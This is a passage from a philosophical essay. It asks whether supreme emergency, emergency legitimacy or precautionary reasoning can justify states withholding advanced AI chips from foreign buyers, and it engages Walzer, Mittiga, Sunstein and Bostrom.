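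Walzer refuses to put numbers on the probabilities, though he thinks the case for bombing grew stronger as a German victory looked more certain. Because he requires the danger to be imminent, a tiny chance of enormous harm does not qualify as a supreme emergency. The same requirement rules out most appeals to supreme emergency over AI in late 2026, when there was good evidence of a serious danger but none showing when it would arrive.

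### Two rival accounts

Brian Orend, a Canadian philosopher, accepts that such emergencies happen but denies that anyone acts rightly in them. *Is There a Supreme Emergency Exemption?* (Orend 2005) rejects the idea that a leader can have a duty to violate a duty. A leader who bombs cities murders civilians, but one who doesn't fails to protect his own civilians from murder. Orend calls this a moral tragedy because every option is wrong. Parkin similarly holds that neither fighting a war to prevent a great disaster nor failing to prevent the disaster can be justified.

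People in such a position will fight to survive whatever philosophers tell them, Orend thinks. He compares them to a man who, attacked by a murderer, grabs a bystander as a shield. The man acts wrongly, but his terror may excuse him. Since people will fight anyway, Orend offers five rules to guide them:

- Take extreme measures only as a last resort.
- Declare publicly what you are going to do.
- Appeal to the international community for help.
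- Act with the right intention, which here means aiming at survival and nothing else.
- Have a reasonable chance of success.

He presents these as prudential rules, meaning advice on how to survive. They don't make the measures right.

Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, replies that governments don't make such decisions in a panic. High-level committees discuss whether to bomb cities, usually with time to compare the alternatives, and they would send out a minister who panicked. For the same reason, an excuse is a poor defense of a licensing system.

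Primoratz keeps the structure of Walzer's doctrine but narrows the cases it covers. He finds several stakes in Walzer's writing, ranging from a threat to morality itself down to a state's loss of independence. He keeps only two, the extermination of a people and its violent expulsion from its land, and calls these moral disasters. He also rejects Walzer's wager, and requires leaders who mean to kill innocent people to have very strong reasons to believe both that the killing will avert the disaster and that nothing else will.

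Human extinction would plainly be a moral disaster in this sense, but losing a technological race to China would not. The demand for evidence is harder for chip controls to meet. They can fail in many ways, so nobody has very strong reasons to believe both that they would work and that nothing else would.

### Dangers without an aggressor

Walzer and Orend were both thinking about threats from enemies. Some AI catastrophes would involve an enemy, such as a group that used a model to make a biological weapon, but developers who meant no harm might also cause a loss of control. In 2008 the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin asked whether either doctrine could cover threats without an enemy, such as plagues and asteroids.

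His test case is the Flu Bug Hatchery. Poor farming families live very close to their pigs and ducks, and there is compelling evidence that a new and deadly flu virus is emerging among them. The families don't know this, and there is no time to explain. Unless somebody acts, the pandemic will nearly wipe out "our" community and kill large numbers of people elsewhere. The only way to stop it is to do something normally forbidden to the farmers, such as isolating them or force-feeding them drugs that sometimes kill. The farmers are innocent, but the danger comes from them.

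Sandin thinks Walzer's doctrine can be extended to cover a virus, which can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can, but he doubts that the doctrine is defensible. Suppose the only way to save one small community would kill far more people than its destruction would, but the victims were so scattered that no other community was in danger of dying out. The doctrine seems to permit this because it puts the survival of communities above everything else, and Sandin finds that hard to accept.

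Orend's rules also fit the flu case, but Sandin argues that they aren't really advice on survival. If officials announced their plan, the farmers might hide or flee and spread the virus faster. If the only drug had a tiny chance of working, a community that cared only about surviving would use it anyway. The rule requiring a reasonable chance of success makes sense as protection for the farmers, so it is really a moral rule. Sandin concludes that people should be extremely wary of appeals to supreme emergency, particularly when there is no aggressor.

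His criticism weakens Orend's theory more than it weakens the rules. Bystanders need moral limits on what others may do to them far more than they need advice on how someone else can survive.

### A buyer who threatens no one

To adapt Sandin's case to compute, suppose the health ministry and universities of a small country order 5,000 advanced chips for medical imaging and weather forecasting. The country has no weapons programme and no company training frontier models. A supplier state refuses the order because a broker might divert the chips to a developer elsewhere, who might use them to train a system nobody can control.

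The small country is in a better moral position than the farmers. The virus is already among the farmers, whereas the dangerous developer is somewhere else and the ministry is at most a place the chips might pass through. A closer analogy would be a village with no flu, where officials forbid people to buy ducks in case a trader takes the birds on to the hatchery. The officials might be right to worry about the trader, but they would have to explain why they stopped the villagers from farming without first watching the trader or inspecting the village's ponds.

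The supplier state's case is also weaker than Sandin's in other ways. Sandin stipulates compelling evidence, near-certain disaster and only one remedy. The supplier state only suspects resale, its estimate of the danger is disputed, and it could try several other measures, including inspecting the ministry's data centre.

### From one community to humanity

Walzer first considers a threat to many nations, then asks whether a threat to one would be enough. He answers yes, "though not without hesitation and worry". Extending the doctrine from one community to humanity therefore looks easy. In his 1988 lecture, he names the destruction of humanity as the only loss greater than that of one's own community.

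The extension works for the size of the danger but not for the authority to act. Walzer's leaders may break the rules partly because of the office they hold. He writes that they might sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, but they can't sacrifice their countrymen. An American president holds such an office only for Americans. Other governments have the same duty to their own people, and they may judge the danger differently. A defender could answer that a passer-by needs no office to pull a child out of a river. That is true, but if he makes other people bear the burden of the rescue, they can fairly ask what entitles him to do so.

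A danger to humanity also removes most of the limits on the response. Walzer allows leaders in a supreme emergency to do whatever is necessary, as long as they don't cause an even worse disaster. Nothing is worse than extinction, so if that is the danger, this limit rules out only measures that might themselves end in extinction. Leaders may not be able to tell which measures those are. Sandin recalls that the scientists who built the first atomic bomb seriously considered whether it could set off a chain reaction throughout the atmosphere. They calculated that it couldn't, but he asks what would have happened if they had been wrong. A government that cut a nuclear-armed rival off from AI chips would have to estimate the risk of war without a comparable calculation to rely on.

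American leaders said that the atomic bombing of Hiroshima prevented a long slaughter in Japan. Walzer replies that the United States was itself threatening much of that slaughter, through an invasion and more firebombing, because it insisted on unconditional surrender when it could have tried negotiating first. In his view, a government can't create a supreme emergency out of its own plans. This is a moral counterpart to Article 25's bar on states that helped cause the danger, and it applies to the United States for the same reason.

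In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Waldron (2020) considers whether a country's enemies may also invoke the doctrine, and whether a whole civilisation must be at stake or only one society. Either answer to the second question is a problem for a supplier state like the United States, because it would support claims that Washington would be unlikely to accept. If one society is enough, China could claim an emergency should it come to believe that a lack of advanced chips left it defenceless, and it could respond by withholding the rare earths that other countries' industries need. If humanity must be at stake, any government that sincerely believed American AI companies were endangering everyone could act against those companies without American consent.

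Waldron reads Walzer as thinking aloud, responsibly, about what happens when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints are no longer viable, rather than proposing to change the laws of war. Walzer's book supports this reading, since he writes that in extremity the issue is "not one of rule-making, but of rule-breaking". An export licensing system consists of rules that officials apply every working day. On Waldron's reading, the doctrine was never meant as a foundation for such a system, though it might help someone to judge a president who stopped one shipment in a desperate week.

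### Norwegian iron ore

The closest wartime parallel to refusing chips for fear of diversion is in Walzer's chapter on neutral countries. In 1939 Germany depended heavily on iron ore from northern Sweden. The Baltic froze in winter, so trains took the ore to the Norwegian port of Narvik, and German ships carried it south through Norway's territorial waters, where Norwegian neutrality protected them from the British navy. Norway was trading normally with both sides. Churchill, then in charge of the navy, wanted to mine the route. He told the cabinet that Britain was fighting for the freedom of small nations and that small nations must not tie its hands.

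The British laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany had been tracking the British plans for months, and it invaded Norway the next day. Germany's ore supply was safe for the rest of the war.

Walzer asks whether defeating Nazism was morally necessary and whether Churchill's mining of Norwegian waters was necessary to achieve it. He thinks the defeat was necessary but the mining wasn't, because Britain wasn't yet facing disaster and was hoping for a quick victory. Refusing chips to a harmless buyer usually fails the second test too. Preventing human extinction may well be necessary, but turning down a health ministry's order is at most a useful precaution.

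Norwegians might have had a duty to give up their neutrality once they saw the danger for themselves, but Walzer denies that Britain could make that judgment for them. They may have been blind or selfish, he writes, but such faults don't turn people into "the resources of the righteous". A Brazilian university could likewise tell the US Commerce Department that if the danger is as great as American officials believe, they should try to persuade Brazilians of it before making them bear the burden.

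Britain's mining of Norwegian waters differs from withholding chips in two ways, both of which strengthen the supplier states' case. The mining put Norwegian lives at risk, whereas refusing to sell chips rarely endangers anyone directly. Britain also had no claim to Norway's waters, but the chips come from the supplier states' own firms.

### When the wrong is refusing chips

The doctrine of supreme emergency exists because the rule against killing innocent people is so strict. A claim to buy chips is much weaker than a claim not to be killed. If a supplier state has good evidence that refusing a shipment will prevent a great harm while doing little harm itself, ordinary necessity already justifies the refusal. Calling the situation a supreme emergency makes it sound more alarming without permitting anything that necessity would have forbidden. The doctrine would matter only if a control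 did much greater harm, for example by depriving a country for years of medical systems that its patients needed to stay alive.

A defender of chip controls can reply that if refusing someone chips is a lesser wrong than killing, a lesser danger should be enough to justify it. Health officials quarantine travellers who sat near an infected passenger, even though most turn out to be healthy. The officials don't have to show that society is about to collapse, as they might have to before forcing anyone to take a dangerous drug. People routinely accept such small burdens for each other's safety. On this view, Walzer's conditions are far too strict for chips, and the buyer's status as an innocent bystander counts against a refusal but doesn't rule it out.

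Walzer gives this reply some support. He defends a neutral country's right to stay out of a war because some of its citizens would die if it joined, but he doubts that protecting their prosperity justifies neutrality in the same way. If a country can impose economic sanctions on an aggressor without being drawn into the fighting, he thinks it is probably bound to do so, even at considerable cost. In a preface he added in 2006, he called for a theory of "force-short-of-war", including embargoes, that would be more permissive than the theory of war. But he had in mind measures against brutal regimes with a record of aggression or massacre. Even in Iraq's case, he noted that the embargo had affected supplies of food and medicine, and that a smarter one should have been possible.

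The reply is a good one, and it makes some refusals to innocent buyers defensible. But a lower threshold also permits a state to do less. The state can no longer argue that the danger is so extreme that other people's claims must give way. It has to weigh those claims, look for gentler measures and compensate for the losses, much as a decent quarantine service feeds the travellers it detains and releases them when the incubation period ends.

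More dangers will also meet a lower threshold. Primoratz reports the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's warning that the exemption for supreme emergencies is persuasive only because it is so rare. If a serious risk with no known date justifies withholding chips from harmless buyers, pandemics, cyberattacks and financial panics may justify withholding other things. Countries that dominate the supply of vaccines, fertiliser or rare earths could use the same argument, and the bystanders harmed would sometimes be Americans.

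The reply depends on the wrong being small, as it is when a shipment arrives a month late. But the wrong grows the longer the denial lasts. A decade-long denial, which might fail Article 25's test, is a much larger wrong, especially when the people excluded have no vote in the state that excludes them, and it takes a greater danger to justify it. A supplier state that relied on the lower threshold in the first year would therefore need stronger evidence in the fifth, even if the rule it was enforcing hadn't changed.

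## Whether safety comes before consent

Necessity and supreme emergency can at most permit a particular act. A state that licenses other people's use of chips year after year needs something closer to a right to rule. On the last version of the emergency argument, a state can have such authority because a government's authority rests first on keeping people safe and only then on their consent, so safety takes priority when the two conflict.

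A prominent defence of this ranking concerns climate change, not AI. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Mittiga (2021) asks whether a government could ever be entitled to use authoritarian power to fight climate change. He calls power authoritarian when it restricts rights, bypasses democracy and is concentrated in the executive.

### Two kinds of legitimacy

A government has what Mittiga calls foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe. It must secure food, water and shelter, prevent avoidable catastrophes, provide disaster relief and repel invaders. It must also be able to keep doing these things, so the government of a peaceful, well-fed country already lacks foundational legitimacy if it couldn't cope with the next disaster.

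Contingent legitimacy depends on using power in ways acceptable to everyone subject to it. Many people today would say that this requires consent, democracy or respect for basic rights. In the seventeenth century, Robert Filmer thought it required a ruler descended from Adam. This kind of legitimacy is called contingent because its standards change with time and place.

His argument then runs roughly as follows:

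1. No government is legitimate unless it keeps its citizens safe.
2. Normally it must also use its power in ways that the people under it can accept.
3. Acceptable government depends on safety, because democracy and rights don't last long amid famine or collapse.
4. In some emergencies, democratic procedures or individual rights stop a government from keeping people safe.
5. In those emergencies safety takes priority, and the government may relax or suspend whatever stands in the way until the danger passes.

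The first premise comes from Thomas Hobbes, who thought any power able to end the "war of all against all" was legitimate and that people should accept it. Mittiga disagrees and follows the twentieth-century philosopher Bernard Williams, who called order, safety and trust the "first" question of politics because a society has to solve it before it can solve any other. But he thought a government that has solved it normally still has to use its power acceptably to be legitimate.

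Putting safety before consent is familiar from the pandemic, when democratic governments delayed elections, banned meetings and restricted travel, often without casting doubt on their right to govern. Mittiga thinks climate change could justify limits on eating meat, censorship of climate denial, and institutions that can overturn a referendum vote against a carbon tax.

The argument needs a further premise, that there is always some legitimate policy. Without it, as the blog post *Democracy and Climate Action* points out, showing that no ordinary policy is legitimate in an emergency doesn't show that an authoritarian one is. Orend rejects this premise in his account of supreme emergency, since he thinks leaders can face a choice in which every option is wrong. Someone who agreed with him could accept that a government loses its authority when it fails to protect people, and still deny that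 seizing more power would restore that authority.

Some people also value other things more than survival. Patrick Henry demanded liberty or death, and Mittiga answers that Henry was rejecting tyranny in normal times, not in a real emergency. That answer is convincing when the alternative is near-certain destruction, but less so when the risk is small or disputed, because people often accept such risks for things they value, as when they drive a long way to see friends.

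### The limits, and the warning

Mittiga takes three limits on emergency power from writing on just war and political violence. The power must be necessary, meaning no other workable response is fast enough or large enough. It must have a reasonable chance of ending the crisis. It must also be proportionate, going only as far as the crisis requires and only into the areas the crisis affects.

A government can't justify emergency measures by citing a danger it is creating. In October 2019 Chilean students protested against a sudden rise in metro fares, and the government sent militarised police to stop them. Much larger protests followed, some of them violent. The government responded with martial law and extreme curfews, which it defended as security measures. Mittiga rejects that defence because the government's own conduct was the real source of the danger, and because it could have tried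 talks, social policies or even an apology.

Keeping people safe also doesn't excuse a government's other wrongs. In the television version of *The Handmaid's Tale*, a commander in a theocracy that enslaves women boasts of cutting carbon emissions by 78 per cent in three years. Mittiga says no environmental record could legitimate such a regime. He also thinks that a government loses its legitimacy if it fails to act on climate change, but that acting isn't enough to make it legitimate if it could have kept some democratic institutions going.

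He presents the paper as a warning, not an endorsement. He says people who want to avoid authoritarian government should prevent the emergencies that only such a government could resolve. Poscharsky (2024), in *Democratic Legitimacy despite climate Emergency*, thinks this evades responsibility, since the paper also makes a capacity for authoritarian rule an essential part of legitimacy. Both descriptions seem fair. A doctor who warns that an untreated infection could lead to amputation accepts amputation in some cases without recommending it.

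The warning gives a supplier state another reason to restrain its own developers before it controls other people's chips.

### Whether rulers know what is safe

The climate measures on Mittiga's list mostly make people comply, on the assumption that their rulers already know what to do. Poscharsky objects that rulers can't protect anyone until they know what the threat is and what would help. Climate scientists have supplied some of that knowledge, but much of the rest is scattered among other people. Farmers know their own land, for example, and governments that want to settle a violent conflict over scarce resources have to listen to the people fighting. If governments can learn such things only by including people in decisions, safety and inclusion depend on each other.

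He allows that rulers might already know enough in some other emergency, but he doubts that anyone could find an example. AI is at most a partial example. Before a frontier model's release, few people besides its developer and some government evaluators know much about how it behaves. But officials who run a chip control also need to know who is reselling the chips, which hospitals depend on them, and which buyers have turned to Chinese suppliers. People abroad know much of this, and they have little reason to share it with officials who never consulted them.

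People affected by chip controls can also resist them by smuggling chips. In *Realist climate action* (2024), Austrup argues that responsible climate policy has to be responsive enough to the people it affects. According to Poscharsky, Austrup expects rulers who ignore those people to meet non-compliance at best and revolt at worst.

### Whether authoritarian governments do better

The fourth premise, that democracy sometimes gets in the way of safety, was the main subject of an exchange in the *Journal of Democracy* in January 2025. Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, point out that Mittiga's own sources on this question give evidence that democracies do more about climate change than other governments, particularly where corruption is low. They also argue that authoritarian rulers cut themselves off from bad news. In China, officials have switched off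 air-pollution monitors when readings rose, or put the monitors in clean areas. Wallace (2025), in *Can democracy solve the climate crisis?*, grants that China may be better than the United States at building power lines, but says that putting thousands of coal miners out of work isn't much easier there.

On the People Power Politics Podcast, Lazar distinguishes between what democracies can't do and what they won't do. Emergency powers exist for dangers that ordinary government can't deal with in time. In her view, democracies could deal with climate change, but some won't, or won't fast enough. A leader who used emergency powers for that reason would be overruling the voters rather than filling a gap in the law.

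In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025), Mittiga replied that he had never claimed authoritarian governments do better. His 2021 paper credits some of them with stringent climate policies but leaves the overall comparison open. He thinks the research is thin and favours neither side, and that corruption and economic development seem to matter more than the type of government. In *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues also doubt that the type of government is the main constraint, since industries that profit from carbon can capture either kind. Mittiga himself places his hope in disruptive protest and in citizens' assemblies with legal power over climate policy, ideally chosen by lot. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace deny that they were defending the status quo.

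Nobody in this exchange showed that giving up democracy makes people safer. That doesn't refute Mittiga if he means only that authoritarian measures would be legitimate in a case where nothing else worked, because such a case might still arise. A supplier state can't use the same defense because it is already using its power, so it has to show that doing so makes people safer.

The dispute matters for chip controls even though most supplier states are democracies. The strengths that Lazar and Wallace see in democracy depend on people being able to punish a government for its mistakes. If a licensing rule delays a Malaysian hospital's new scanner software for a year, no American official is likely to lose an election over it. A democratic government can therefore hear as little from the foreigners it controls as an autocrat hears from his subjects.

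### From climate to compute

To defend calling climate change an emergency, Mittiga imagines an asteroid that is highly likely to hit Earth by the end of the century. Governments would have decades to respond, so the danger would be neither sudden nor brief, but he thinks it would still be an emergency that could justify special powers. The example fits AI less well than it fits climate change. In the example, astronomers agree that a collision is likely, and any government with a telescope could check their work. Governments also know the main cause of climate change and can set targets for emissions. Experts on AI disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely at all, and chip controls are a disputed remedy. The response to the asteroid is also multilateral, while most chip controls are not.

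Lazar and Wallace argue that it could not be necessary for any single country to turn to authoritarian climate policy, because this would achieve too little unless other key states did the same. That objection is weaker for compute, because the chip supply chain is so narrow that one or two governments can change what developers almost everywhere can build, at least until China catches up.

Mittiga's argument about climate emergencies carries over to AI most easily when a government is controlling companies in its own country. In a climate emergency, Mittiga would let a government limit property rights so that it could nationalise, close or repurpose companies, particularly in energy and agriculture. If advanced AI is a comparable danger, the US government could override the objections of OpenAI or Anthropic for the sake of Americans, who elect it and would be safer. The argument needs a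 further step to justify US control of a data centre in Malaysia.

### From citizens to foreigners

Mittiga's two kinds of legitimacy cover different groups of people. A government owes safety to its citizens, but it must use its power in ways acceptable to everyone subject to it. Inside one country these are mostly the same people, so the difference rarely matters, but it matters a great deal under chip controls. The Malaysian operator is subject to American power, so he can demand that its use be acceptable to him, but he isn't one of the people whose safety gives the American government its authority.

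When a government locks down its own citizens in a pandemic, each of them gives up some freedom and gets some protection, from an institution whose basic job is to protect them. So it is plausible that their safety takes priority over their consent. But if the United States restricts the operator to protect Americans, he gives up the freedom and they get the protection. The five premises don't imply that one person's safety takes priority over another's consent. A supplier state could still argue that the added protection justifies the restriction, but that is the necessity argument, under which the state must first exhaust the alternatives and must compensate bystanders.

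Poscharsky notices the same gap for climate change. He writes that the theory assumes a national setting and leaves open whose safety counts. If only residents or citizens count, a country not threatened by climate change would have no reason to cut its emissions. A supplier state that reasoned this way could ignore how its controls affected people abroad.

Foreigners also can't remove the government that controls them. Mittiga quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's minimal definition of democracy, which requires that people be free to choose and remove governments. Citizens under emergency rule may lose some of that freedom for a while, but they can hope to get it back. Brazilians have never had a vote on American export rules, so they have no vote to lose in an emergency or regain when it ends.

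The argument could still apply to the Malaysian operator through his own government, which does owe Malaysians safety. If it judged that AI endangered them and that American licensing would help, it could accept the licensing on their behalf, perhaps even against local opposition in a true emergency. But its acceptance would have to be a real choice. Poscharsky cites Williams's principle that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced it. A government that agrees only because its companies would otherwise lose their chips hasn't shown that the terms are acceptable.

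### A state that protects everyone

A defender could best repair the argument by saying that authority comes from the protection a government gives, and that citizenship is only the usual sign of who receives it. If American controls prevent an AI catastrophe, they protect Brazilians as well as Americans, and Brazil's own government might have been unable to do so. Mittiga opens his paper with a line from John Locke that calls the preservation of mankind the fundamental law of nature. He also expects climate change to spread a "stewardship" standard, under which governments must attend to people who have no voice, such as future generations.

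Protection surely gives people some reason to cooperate with whoever provides it. Suppose one farmer maintains the only dam that keeps a valley from flooding. The other farmers have good reason not to damage the dam and probably ought to help with its upkeep, but they don't have to let him decide what they plant. Mittiga takes a similar view of China, denying that its government could become legitimate through climate policy alone. He also leaves open whether people have a duty to obey a legitimate government, so a supplier state that met his standard would still need another argument for why foreigners must follow its rules. And if the Dutch and Taiwanese governments protected everyone too, they would have the same claim as the supplier state, even when the three governments' rules conflicted.

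The supplier state would have to earn even the dam-keeper's modest standing. People abroad would have to actually be safer, which is hard to claim while American companies make the models that attacked real systems during tests. The state would also have to show that it was protecting foreigners for their own sake, and the best evidence would be a decision that favored their interests when they conflicted with its own. Suppose an American company wanted to release a model that rich countries could defend themselves against and poor ones couldn't. The government could begin to build a record of such decisions by stopping the release, or by giving up a control that helped American firms but made nobody safer.

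The protection would also have to last. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to be able to keep people safe in the future, and foreigners' protection now depends on who wins American elections. A treaty that later presidents couldn't easily abandon would protect foreigners more reliably than a policy does.

Someone outside the supplier state would need to be able to check all this. Hobbes had no good answer to who judges whether a ruler is protecting people, and sometimes suggested that only God could hold the ruler to account. A Brazilian is in much the same position if officials in Washington tell her that their controls keep her safe but won't show her the evidence. Wales has a commissioner who tries to make sure today's politicians consider future generations. A supplier state could appoint a similar commissioner to speak for foreign chip users, although those users would still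 have no vote.

British Columbia has gone further with its wildfires. Lazar and Wallace write that the province once sidelined the expertise of the Tsilhqot'in Nation, an Indigenous people who had managed fire on their land for millennia. The Nation pressed for accountability, which helped lead to a system of partnerships in which each emergency power can go to whichever government is best placed to use it. For example, local people might plan an evacuation while provincial officials move the supplies. The system is still untested, but the governments involved agree on their plans and practise them before a fire starts.

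## Precaution when both action and inaction could be catastrophic

A supplier state that can't show that a catastrophe is near, or even likely, may appeal to the precautionary principle instead. Hungary lost its case over the Danube dams partly because its scientists suspected serious damage but couldn't prove it, and precautionary rules are meant for such situations. Much of the rules' appeal comes from cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease and often got it too late to prevent severe damage.

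Precaution also doesn't require the harm to be imminent. If a harm is decades away but the only effective measures have to start now, precaution supports starting now. A state that defends its chip controls this way has to show that the danger is serious and credible, but not that it is close or certain. It also has to show that the controls aren't the greater danger, which is much harder.

### Weak and strong versions

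The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) finds this sensible. A government might reasonably limit low-level exposure to a carcinogen before anyone has established beyond dispute that such exposure harms people.

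The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points to many cases in which people used the lack of final proof to argue against regulation. These cases count against critics who call the weak version of the precautionary principle empty because everyone already accepts it. Applied to AI, the weak version rules out the argument that governments should do nothing until the experts agree, but it doesn't favour chip controls over any other measure.

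A stronger version came from the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met to define the principle. They held that when an activity threatens health or the environment, precautionary measures should be taken even if the science isn't settled, and that the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof. On this view, an AI developer would have to show that a new model was safe before training it. They also called for an "open, informed and democratic" process that includes the people who might be affected, and for a study of all the alternatives. When an American official decides what a Malaysian company may do with its chips, the process meets none of these conditions, so the full Wingspread statement doesn't support a supplier state acting alone.

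In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong version of the principle because it gives no guidance, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", since each of them creates some risk. Approving a new vaccine risks side effects and refusing it risks deaths from the disease, so a regulator who must avoid all risks of harm can do neither.

Defenders of precaution reply that hardly anyone holds the principle he is attacking. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are usually far from equal. This answer works well for asbestos, where a ban cost money but people died without one. It is less helpful for AI compute, because the disagreement there is largely about whether one danger is greater, and which one.

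### The maximin rule

Philosophers have tried to turn precaution into an exact decision rule. The usual candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If u(a, s) is the value of option a in state s of the world, the rule is to choose the a with the largest minimum of u(a, s) over all s.

People can apply this rule without knowing any probabilities, which makes it attractive under what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between two options. The first leads to either getting $100 or getting shot, and the second to either getting $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you would be wise to choose the second.

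Maximin can also give silly advice. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, the first three of which he takes from John Rawls:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
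- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes nobody could accept.
- The threats are realistic.

In 2006, he thought that climate change and genetically modified crops could plausibly meet these conditions. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, remarks that the crop example now looks badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single rule could capture what people mean by caution, and that a handful of practices from navigation do so better.

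An AI catastrophe could meet three of Gardiner's conditions. Its probability is unknown, extinction is unacceptable, and enough well-informed people take the danger seriously to call it realistic. The remaining condition, that decision-makers care little about the gains they give up, is harder to meet. As Sunstein points out, eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary benefits to health, safety and wealth. People in the supplier states would keep many of those benefits under chip controls, since their own companies would still have chips. They may therefore care little about the benefits lost elsewhere, even though the loss would matter greatly to a hospital that couldn't buy a scanner because of the controls.

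Maximin also assumes that the cautious option actually removes the worst case. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has an example about a dying lake that shows what happens when it might not. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but it will harm animals that drink the water. One group of scientists thinks the iron will work, another thinks the lake will recover by itself, and a third thinks it will die whatever anyone does. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the values are:

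| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, favours doing nothing, because adding iron could lead to both harms at once. Chip controls can also fail, so the worst outcome with a control is an AI catastrophe after years of exclusion, which is no better than the worst outcome without one. A supplier state therefore can't use maximin to defend a control that reduces the danger without eliminating it.

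A different rule, minimax regret, favours the option that could leave you least worse off than if you had chosen otherwise. Adding iron can leave you at most 5 points worse off than doing nothing, while doing nothing can leave you 7 points worse off than adding iron, so this rule favours the iron. By similar reasoning, it would favour a chip control as long as an AI catastrophe would be much worse than anything the control could cause. Two rules that are both meant to be cautious therefore lead to opposite choices about the same measure.

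### Precautions against catastrophe

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gives three reasons for taking precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And when nobody knows the probabilities, an ordinary calculation of expected loss may be impossible.

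His 2024 paper adds limits to the use of maximin. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are fairly similar, and the precaution doesn't itself cause very large losses. He imagines a society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser but still serious hazards, some of them 90 per cent likely. If it spends heavily to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards it can be fairly sure of.

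He still favours strong protective measures when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, and he names AI among the examples. He writes that such measures would help people sleep better, and if they turn out to be excessive, "well, so be it". That attitude is reasonable for a society that bears the burden of its own precautions, but under a chip control, Americans may sleep better while much of the burden of excessive caution falls on Brazilians and Malaysians.

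*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better foundation for precaution than ignorance of the odds. Risk-avoidance is the view that people may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know exactly how likely those outcomes are, which is how most people think about insurance. It gives a supplier state a more defensible argument for control than maximin does, but it also supports an argument against control, because someone who gives extra weight to extinction should also give extra weight to a permanent dictatorship.

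### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest precautionary case for strong global control in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far by luck.

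Bostrom gives nuclear weapons as an example of that luck, because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or removed all the materials. Sooner or later a few people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, greed or curiosity.

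His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, no mechanism reliably solves problems between states when their vital security interests are involved, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

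If the hypothesis is true, Bostrom sees only two general remedies. One is policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor at a cost of perhaps $140 per person a year. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they don't want to. Some dangers would require both. He also mentions competition to build superintelligent AI, in which the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

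Bostrom writes that a single superpower would suffice for his hypothesis, provided it was dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He says this to separate stability from legitimacy, though a defender of unilateral compute controls could have written the same passage. The power that stabilises the world need not use "only fully legitimate means", so the hypothesis could be true without giving that superpower any right to rule.

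He also regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not judge whether more surveillance and global governance would be good overall, because he sets aside most of the arguments against them. He does say that such powers could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If the wrong ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might stop permanently.

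*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reply to Bostrom, identifies another drawback. People often value political liberty because it promotes technological progress. If progress is likely to end in disaster, that reason for valuing liberty becomes a reason to restrict it. Those who value liberty for its own sake will find this argument less persuasive, but they would still have to say how much danger they would accept to keep it.

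### Chips, uranium and glass

Bostrom thinks that restricting materials works well against some threats and not at all against others. Governments can guard uranium because it is scarce, which is part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons, but they couldn't guard a material as common as glass. Advanced chips are closer to uranium for now, because so few firms can make them. This is the best precautionary argument for controlling chips in particular, but it supports a much smaller measure than making everyone wear a surveillance camera.

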